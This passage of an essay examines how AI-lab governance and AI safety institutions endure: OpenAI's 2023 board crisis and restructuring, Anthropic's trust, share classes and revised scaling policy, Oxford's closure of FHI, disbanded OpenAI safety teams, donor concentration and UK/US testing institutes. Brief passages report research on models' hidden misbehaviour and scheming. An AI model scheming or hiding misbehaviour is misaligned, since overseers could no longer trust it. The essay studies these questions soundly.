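The gap is too large to ignore, but foundation ownership probably didn't cause all of it. Founders usually give foundations companies that are already successful, because there is little point in giving away one that is about to fail. The gift may also come late. If a company passes to a foundation at the age of 30, a study that counts from the company's birth would credit the foundation with 30 years of survival it had nothing to do with. And many companies disappear because somebody buys them, which a controlling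 foundation can prevent. A takeover may end a company's independence without being a failure. A better test would start counting on the day of the gift, match each company with a similar one of the same age, and count bankruptcies and takeovers separately. An even better test would use a change in inheritance tax that pushed some founders towards foundations for reasons unrelated to how their companies were doing.

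We would learn little about missions from even a perfect study of survival. Many Danish foundations exist partly to keep the company going, so their purpose rarely conflicts with its commercial success. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power most dramatically in October 2025, because it wanted faster change at Novo Nordisk, which was losing ground to a competitor. The company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair took over. This shows that a foundation can replace a board within weeks, but not that it would do so to protect a mission at the expense of profit.

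The Danish foundations also own large stakes in their companies, so a foundation loses money if its board runs the company badly. They are therefore a better comparison for OpenAI, whose foundation owns about a quarter of the business, than for Anthropic, whose trust owns no shares in the company.

### OpenAI's board wins a vote and loses the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, because it needed far more money than donors would give. The nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

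On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back four days after his removal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The reasons for his removal are still disputed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, cites an independent review that attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, while Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that safety was reportedly one of the reasons.

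OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman, and nobody overruled it in law. But it could not make employees stay, and a company without staff would have been no use to its mission. Lassalle had won his argument with the German workers' association in much the same way, by threatening to leave.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares and a charitable budget but would have lost direct oversight of the business, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's for-profit plan includes a public benefit corporation*. OpenAI said that investors wanted conventional shares and "less structural bespokeness". The investors had also stipulated that $6.6 billion of their money would turn into debt if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

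In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. This is probably the best recent example of public officials enforcing a charter. Former employees and campaigners had objected loudly too, and so had Musk, a co-founder who was suing the company, but the two officials had the power to block the deal. (Musk's lawsuit went to trial, and in May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him.)

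The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the public benefit corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special Class N share would preserve this power even if the foundation sold its whole stake. The foundation's directors would then control a company without the foundation having any share in its profits, and the comparison with Denmark would no longer hold.

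The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. It has this power under a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, so the company can't quietly withdraw it. Ordinarily, though, an internal group assesses each model's risks and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough, so the committee has to overrule that decision to stop a release.

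The foundation may be reluctant to do so. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the settlement stronger than the earlier plan. OpenAI has kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In July, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering a stock market listing in 2027. A listing would create many more owners with a financial reason to want the memorandum changed.

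### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of a half-strength guardian

The Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that OpenAI's old board harmed its own cause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from profit-seeking investors, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. In 2023 OpenAI's guardians thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but he stayed and they left, as did prominent safety researchers later.

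The paper's title refers to an older case. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though the dispute may not have caused all of that fall. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls, against the directors' wishes. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

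Fried concludes that guardians who are hard to remove will do damage. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, makes almost the opposite argument, that a mission-driven subsidiary is dangerously exposed to a parent company that owns all of it. It proposes that the law should give the parent duties towards the subsidiary's mission. The facts fit both arguments, because the directors could start a fight with Unilever but lacked the power to win it.

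Fried and Reiter count only three for-profit businesses that have ever had guardians who could override investors, though this seems to leave out the Danish foundations, which can also outvote investors. Three cases can't establish a rule, and two of them each involve only a single crisis. But in both crises, the guardians' first serious use of their power left them with less of it.

### Anthropic's trust and the sale of shares

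Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than this legal status because the law allows directors to put the public ahead of profit but doesn't make them answer to the public if they don't.

Anthropic gave one special share, called Class T, to a purpose trust with room for five trustees. They have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. The trustees' power is to choose directors, and they were entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats. They don't run the company or approve its products.

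The trustees have not always used their power to appoint directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that one of the trust's board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie under the charter at that time. For at least four months, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one, and the trustees could have restored it by making one appointment.

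Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the company describes what each class of share can do:

| Share | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other investors | One vote each |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | Almost no votes |
| Class T | The trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of directors |
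| Class F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |

The founders' share was new. It always carries 50.1% of the votes, no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic sells. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes. If the founders can't agree, the votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

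The trust's majority is also less secure than "four of seven" suggests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders are likely to control the committee. The committee already includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. The trust counts as one, so its own power has helped a founder get a say over its fourth director.

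Who can abolish the trust matters even more. Before the listing, the trust had to consent before its share could be converted into an ordinary one, but a supermajority of investors could apparently end the trust under a separate agreement that Anthropic hadn't published. As late as 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Fried approved of the investors' power, arguing that guardians who know they can lose their jobs will avoid going too far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees back them.

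If that is right, the structure protects the founders' judgement from investors, but gives the public much less protection if that judgement is poor. This may be what Anthropic intended, since it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The structure will work well for as long as that description is true. The OpenAI crisis suggests that founders with their staff's support would probably win a fight with the trust, whatever legal powers the trust had.

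When most of the founders have gone, their special share and the employees' votes will end. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then split into three groups elected in different years, which makes a sudden takeover harder. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. In Weber's terms, the founders have scheduled when their personal authority will become the authority of an office. They haven't shown that the trustees will know how to use it, and trustees who have deferred to founders for years may get little practice.

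*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI with Google, a conventional company, and concludes that all of them settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of building AI. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash in June 2026, but it has agreed to pay some $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. If its directors stopped training new models for a year, it would still have to make most of those payments. The contracts may constrain a future board more than the company's public purpose does.

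### How Anthropic changed its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was never part of this legal structure. The company published it in September 2023 and promised to pause training more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safety measures for them. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this general promise. Anthropic said it would instead consider delaying development if it thought that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular public reports on risk.

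Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued. If careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic added that tests for dangerous abilities had often produced unclear results, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

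Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the plans for more openness but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment raising an alarm. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, calls the old policy "the mast it untied", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

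Anthropic could release itself from its promise. Its board could approve a new policy after consulting the trust, without permission from a court, a regulator or the public. People who had relied on the promise in 2023, for example by joining the company, had no obvious way to enforce it.

Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but it would have been just as valid in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, and at that point the developer can nearly always point to a rival. Thezvi reads the prospectus as making the same argument, because Anthropic says that slowing down has to happen across the industry.

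The company could have made the promise harder to break by writing it into the charter and requiring the trustees' consent to change it. But it would then have had to decide exactly which test results should stop a training run, and in 2023 nobody knew how to measure most of the dangers. Its lawyers would probably have told it to promise much less.

### Should a mission last for ever?

John M. Olin, the industrialist whose foundation funded law and economics programmes, asked his trustees to spend all its money within a generation of his death. He had watched the Ford Foundation come to support causes that many businessmen disliked. Henry Ford II resigned from its board in 1976 and complained that its staff showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had funded it. Olin died in 1982, and his foundation closed in 2005 after giving away about $370 million.

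Olin protected his intentions by relying on people who had known him. This avoids the problem of succession but gives up all later influence. If the conservative legal movement needs long-term funding in 2030, it will have to find another donor. The Ford Foundation, by contrast, is still making grants, and people who like its later work won't think that anything went wrong. It didn't break its charter either, because the charter allowed almost anything "for the public welfare". A purpose as broad as that, or as the benefit of humanity, can't do much to hold an organisation to its original mission.

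A precise purpose has the opposite fault, because it can preserve its author's mistakes. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school for poor white orphan boys. His trustees followed the will faithfully, and the school admitted its first Black pupils only in 1968, after years of lawsuits. People who write rules for AI today are probably making mistakes that will look obvious in ten years. Fried argues that those who design a structure tend to picture the current directors in charge of it, and should instead imagine successors they wouldn't like.

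Permanence is expensive too. Suppose that the hypothetical testing institute needs $5 million a year and can earn 5% on its savings after inflation. An endowment that lasts for ever would have to be

$5 million ÷ 0.05 = $100 million.

To pay for ten years, it needs only

$5 million × (1 − 1.05^−10) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $39 million.

Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within ten years would rather spend the other $61 million now, on more testers or a second institute. They also needn't care much about what happens when Anthropic's founders retire. thezvi remarks that the founders' special share should end well after Anthropic expects the singularity, the point at which AI progress escapes human control or understanding.

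Although short timelines are a good argument against endowments, they are a poor one against entrenching a few rules. If only five years remain, nobody will have time to repair a board that has stopped objecting to anything. OpenAI's board lost its fight in four days. The belief that AI is moving quickly was also one of Anthropic's reasons for loosening its promise, and any company under pressure will be tempted to use the same reason.

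The testing institute could raise ten years of funding and make only two things hard to change: its right to publish without a funder's approval, and a ban on companies choosing its trustees. Neither depends on which tests turn out to be useful. In the eighth year, the trustees would have to persuade new donors that the institute still deserved to exist.

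## What does AI safety research depend on to survive?

In its eighth year, the testing institute would have to find new donors in a field that long had only one large donor. Money is also not enough if a university or company can close a funded research group, as Oxford University and OpenAI have both done since 2024.

### How the field grew

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest dangers to humanity's future. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that for years most academics considered such work "very fringe".

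Large donations to AI safety research began after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent $1.2 million on technical AI safety that year and $43.2 million in 2017, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. Its technical spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. Its grants included $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley in 2016 and $55 million to a policy centre at Georgetown in 2019. Training programmes soon followed. The best known, MATS, pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic built their own safety teams and hired many of the people whom donors had helped to train.

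The grant figures come from a dataset published in 2026, which lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including foundings, grants, papers and closures. The events involve 129 actors and 18 research directions, and each entry has a primary source and a confidence rating. The 79 itemised grants total $764 million, about 54% from philanthropists and 44% from governments. However, much of the government money is announced budgets, such as £100 million for Britain's testing institute, and some of it may never reach researchers.

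A separate keyword search, which counts each paper once, found 351 AI safety preprints in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. Some of that growth may only reflect wider use of the search terms.

The number of events is a poor measure of growth, because the dataset covers recent years in much more detail than early ones. It has 24 foundings in 2024 and seven in 2025, which could mean a slowdown or a less thorough search. It has only three closures in 21 years, but small groups that quietly stopped work probably left no announcement, so organizations in the field look more likely to survive than they are. The dataset doesn't count researchers, and any headcount would depend heavily on whether it included company staff who make products more reliable.

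The dataset is more useful for following research directions. A direction can outlast the group that started it, or lose its main group before its problems are solved. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and is now standard practice at AI companies. The number of papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but few people still think of it as a safety topic. The mathematical study of idealised agents did worse, and MIRI, which specialised in it, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

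### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024 without having spent much of its largest grant. Open Philanthropy had awarded it £13.3 million in 2018, from the largest donation its host, Oxford's philosophy faculty, had ever received.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of the institute, which began as a three-year project with three researchers besides Bostrom. It did some of its early research mainly to pay the bills. Money became easier to find after Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), and the staff grew to about 40. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Staff had long complained about the bureaucracy. Getting a small grant into the institute's account once took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it.

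Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives more of the other side. FHI had grown larger than the faculty it belonged to. Its staff travelled without risk assessments, and they once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. These were small matters, but the faculty also judged research by papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that might improve the world. In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg agrees that the institute neglected university politics. The faculty's reasons are harder to judge, because its chair declined to comment and the university issued only a short, vague statement.

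In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him for several months while it investigated, then concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university later said that the email had played no part in FHI's closure and that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute. But FHI had no deputy with the authority to negotiate, and Ough was told that during the suspension the university would not discuss the institute's future with Bostrom's staff because that was a matter for the director.

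FHI's senior staff considered hiring a chief executive, moving to the physics faculty, joining a college or leaving Oxford, but they were reluctant to give up the university's name. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, had left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has done well since, which suggests that the others might have survived by leaving too, although AI governance was becoming an unusually easy subject to fund. The faculty wasn't hostile to all work of this kind, since the Global Priorities Institute, which did more conventional academic work on similar questions, outlived FHI there.

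Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's staff continued their work elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord works on AI governance in another part of Oxford, Sandberg joined a new research centre, and others went to AI companies, think tanks and governments. The closing statement on the institute's website says that companies, agencies and nonprofits now study topics that once struggled to find a place in a single department. That seems true of AI safety, but it is less clear who would now hire a philosopher, a biologist and a computer scientist to work together on a subject that nobody takes seriously yet.

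Sandberg advises funders that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. FHI's experience only partly supports this. Its 2018 grant was large and unrestricted, but the institute still needed the faculty's permission to use it to hire anyone.

### OpenAI's disbanded teams

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team until both resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it promised. In a thread quoted by Lawfare, Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling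 for compute".

The Decoder reported that OpenAI would fold the work into its general safety research, and that another co-founder, John Schulman, would take over Leike's role. By August Schulman had left too, and a later Fortune article (2024) named seven more safety researchers who had gone. Leike went to Anthropic, so some of the team's skill moved to a competitor. OpenAI continued some related research. In 2025 it worked with the nonprofit Apollo Research on training that cut models' hidden misbehaviour about thirtyfold in tests but didn't eliminate it.

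OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. In early 2026 it moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam left that July, saying it was possible to work on AI safety from outside a frontier company. The head of OpenAI's Safety Systems group left the same month, during a reorganisation that merged the safety teams with research, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga de ejecutivos* (2026).

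The end of Mission Alignment is weaker evidence of trouble than the end of Superalignment, because the team's job was to promote the mission, not to run experiments. There is also a decent argument for merging safety teams with research, since people who sit beside those training a model may notice a problem earlier and get it fixed more easily. But outsiders can at least ask whether a separate team still exists and who runs it. Once its members have scattered, nobody outside can tell how much work on the original problem continues.

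OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on a promise of computing power that the company could break without legal consequences. A company that wants people to believe such a promise could publish how much computing power its safety researchers use every quarter.

### The Anthropic donors

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at $37.8 billion. It used a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026:

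0.018 × $380 billion × 0.80 ≈ $5.5 billion each.

Transformer rounded this down to $5.4 billion before multiplying by seven. The combined $37.8 billion is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given to all causes in its history. Later in the year, one speculative market implied a valuation of $850 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $85 billion. The pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to malaria nets or political campaigns. Other employees also have shares to give away.

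Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar and has paid for much of AI safety research. They may well want to support the groups that test Anthropic's models and criticise its policies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the February 2026 revision of the company's safety policy, under which outside reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. He has also written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers.

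Critics worry that this money would change which groups exist, even if no donor asked for a softer report. Anthropic's staff share an employer, many friends and a financial interest in its success. They will prefer groups whose work seems sensible to them, such as those that design tests the company can use. A group that thinks Anthropic should stop training models will seem less sensible, so it will stay small. Hiring adds to the effect, since people who think the company shouldn't exist rarely apply to work there. Under Carpenter and Moss's checklist this wouldn't count as capture, because nobody intends it, but the public would still hear less from the company's harshest critics.

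One version of the argument comes with predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that have called for binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR, the nonprofit evaluator, will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

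It is useful to have these three predictions in writing, but the 40% threshold is too easy to reach. The 2026 dataset records about $335 million of grants between January 2024 and June 2026, or $134 million a year. If other funding stayed at that level, Anthropic donors would make up 40% of the total by giving about $89 million a year, which is less than 0.25% of the founders' pledges. They could pass the threshold while being completely fair. METR might also grow slowly because it turns down donations to protect its independence. The prediction about groups that want binding limits is the best of the three, but a fair test would compare those groups with others of similar size and record, since donors sometimes reject applicants for good reasons.

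Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI, says that Coefficient Giving won't fund it because the grant-maker serves Anthropic's interests. She may be right about the grant-maker's views, but as a rejected applicant she isn't neutral, and a funder could think that a campaign was ineffective without considering Anthropic's financial interests.

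Anthropic's defenders reply that it employs thousands of people who disagree about many things, and that some of them may well fund its critics. Older foundations with no connection to AI companies, including Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund work in the field. Governments have announced about $339 million, by the dataset's count, but some of that pays for their own institutes and doesn't help a nonprofit that has lost its donor. Coefficient Giving has said that it holds too large a share of the field's funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, but Anthropic's employees won't do much to correct them if they ask Coefficient Giving where to send their money.

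AI safety groups have different rules about accepting money from the AI industry. METR told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it is usually stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees when Transformer asked. Transformer's publisher refuses such gifts for now, which is the simplest rule and probably the right one for any group that evaluates Anthropic's models. To support other groups, Anthropic's founders could permanently give money to a fund and let people with no stake in the company choose who gets it.

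### How many funders is that, really?

A group with four donors may depend almost entirely on one of them. Suppose that the hypothetical testing institute gets 60% of its $5 million budget from its largest donor, 20% from the next, and 10% from each of two others. To find out how many equal donors would be just as concentrated, square each share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

1 ÷ (0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 1 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2.4.

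So its four donors are worth about 2.4 equal ones. The answer changes a good deal if some of them make their decisions together:

| Who pays | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|
| Four donors who decide separately | 2.4 |
| The same four, but the two largest follow one adviser | 1.5 |
| Ten Anthropic employees replace the largest donor and decide separately | 10.4 |
| The same ten employees, but they all decide alike | 2.4 |

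Ten people whose wealth is in one company's shares may well behave like one donor, and all stop giving after the same bad quarter.

The same calculation for the philanthropic grants in the 2026 dataset gives about 3.2 equal funders. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants leave out some of its spending, and using its annual totals instead lowers the result to about 2.6. Both figures are rough because they add up many years and treat every funder as independent, but they suggest that funding for the field's nonprofits as a whole is about as concentrated as the invented institute's.

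### What reserves and longer grants change

If the institute's largest donor leaves, it loses $3 million a year. A reserve of $2.5 million, or six months' spending, would cover the gap for 10 months. A full year's reserve of $5 million would last 20 months, or 30 months if the institute also cut its annual spending to $4 million immediately. Saving that much means giving up a year's worth of testing, and donors who expect dangerous AI soon may not want their money sitting in a bank.

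Longer grants are cheaper for the institute. The donor could replace its yearly $3 million with three overlapping three-year grants, each paying $1 million a year, with one ending every year. If the donor stopped renewing them, the institute would lose $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $3 million in the third. With the $5 million reserve, it could keep its full staff for two years and eight months. That might be long enough to find another donor, or at least to finish its tests and hand over the methods.

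None of this makes the institute less dependent on one donor, who may fail to keep a promise. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a foundation built on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in about six months. Then his company collapsed in a fraud, and some groups had to return money they had already received. Anthropic's shares are backed by a real business, so recipients are unlikely to have to return gifts its employees have already made, but gifts they have only promised could shrink if the share price falls.

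### Is the field too closed?

AI safety researchers often skip academic journals because the models change too quickly. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that this is like three years in other fields. Many researchers post their results online and get detailed comments much sooner. The quality of academic review has also declined, and some overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT.

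Quick comments from friends are of limited use because friends tend to share the writer's assumptions. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering methods already in the literature. One group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims, with ape language research from about fifty years ago. Scientists who hoped that apes could use language read too much into what the apes did, and people who fear rogue AI could make the same mistake. The group takes scheming seriously and wants better experiments. Krueger once asked people in AI safety why they didn't publish in academic venues, and a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

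Stronger academic roots would also reduce the field's dependence on donors, because a foundation can't dismiss a professor with a permanent post. FHI was vulnerable even at Oxford, which eventually closed it, because most of its researchers had no such protection. The institute hired people for two or three years at a time and offered extensions to perhaps 30%. This let it take chances on unusual people, but it also meant that the faculty could end the institute by letting the remaining contracts run out.

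Nonprofits can get outside criticism without moving into universities. A funder could require grantees to pay academics with no ties to the field to review each important result within two weeks, and to publish the reviews alongside the result.

### Is the field short of founders?

Some people who run training programmes argue that AI safety gives too much status to researchers and writers and too little to founders. A good founder creates jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist, whereas a good researcher may only take a job that someone almost as good would have filled.

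Sceptics doubt that the field needs more groups. The dataset lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, which doesn't suggest a shortage, and many of the new ones have one to five staff. An inexperienced founder has no boss to learn from and may wait years to find out whether the work was useful. Recruitment can also backfire. Someone who helped run workshops for possible AI safety researchers between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the clearest change was a participant leaving a job outside machine learning to help make OpenAI's models more capable.

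People also disagree about the quality of new recruits. The organisers of MATS say that participants' technical ability has risen steadily, while critics say that recent groups understand less about why AI might be catastrophic. Both could be right, because a programme that selects mainly for technical skill will admit more people who want a good job in AI but aren't particularly worried about the technology.

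The AI safety field probably lacks people who could take over from founders. If one person in a three-person group raises the money and chooses the research, the group will probably close when that person leaves. A donor could pay for a deputy at a group that already does good work instead of starting a new group. A deputy would cost about as much as another researcher, and the trustees would have someone to appoint when the founder leaves.

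## How durable are the public bodies and formal standards for AI?

A government testing institute doesn't rely on a large donor who might leave, but it does depend on ministers and legislators, whom voters can replace. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced AI models. Both countries have since changed government. Both institutes are still open under new names, but the British one now has far more money and influence.

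### Two institutes, two elections

Britain's institute belongs to the science ministry, and Labour kept it after defeating the Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He wanted the name to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The government promised that the institute's work "won't change", as Jennings-Trace reported in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The same plan included a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Ministers who hope a company will improve those services have some reason to dislike a damaging report on its models, especially one by their own staff.

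The Biden administration put the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed in NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

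Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the two institutes in July 2026:

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no law of its own | Part of a Commerce Department agency, with no law of its own |
| Yearly budget | Nearly $90 million | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of Britain's |
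| Access to models | Companies' consent | Companies' consent |

Congress provides $10 million of CAISI's $15 million budget. The other $5 million is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, so a third of the budget is temporary. IFP, a think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for the tasks the administration's AI plan gives CAISI. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

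In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CAISI had apparently run tests only days before the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between people close to the president.

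The UK AI Security Institute is much closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. It also has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI is small enough for one person to matter a great deal. Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety in July, and by September he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

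OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their recent models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The reports may not include everything CAISI found, since the companies wrote them and CAISI could have told them about problems privately. But as long as CAISI can't publish its findings, it will struggle to show that it deserves more money.

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to American testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Trump's 2026 order invites developers to submit their most capable models before release but explicitly rules out compulsory approval. A company that disliked its last result could submit its next model a week later than usual, and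 the testers would have to work with less time.

### Is it politics or capture?

An elected government has the right to change what a public institute works on. If ministers care more about cyberattacks than about biased hiring software, they can say so and let voters judge them. They have much less right to change or hide what the institute finds, or to treat a company's results differently because they dislike the company.

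By this test, both renamings were ordinary politics. Burns's removal is harder to classify. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A government could reasonably hesitate to let someone judge a former employer's models, but Burns could have stayed out of Anthropic's tests. The same concern would apply to Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

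The ban on publishing is the most worrying change. It hides results that would reassure people, and it leaves the public unable to tell whether officials ignored a warning. Some test results might help hackers, but that would be a good reason to delay or shorten particular reports, not to withhold all of them. The objection isn't only partisan. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director in June to ask that publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

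None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires evidence that an industry caused the change. It looks more like interference by politicians, but the effect on the institute's usefulness could be the same. The American health agency that angered back surgeons in the 1990s also survived by giving up the publications that had made it useful.

### How Europe turns a standard into law

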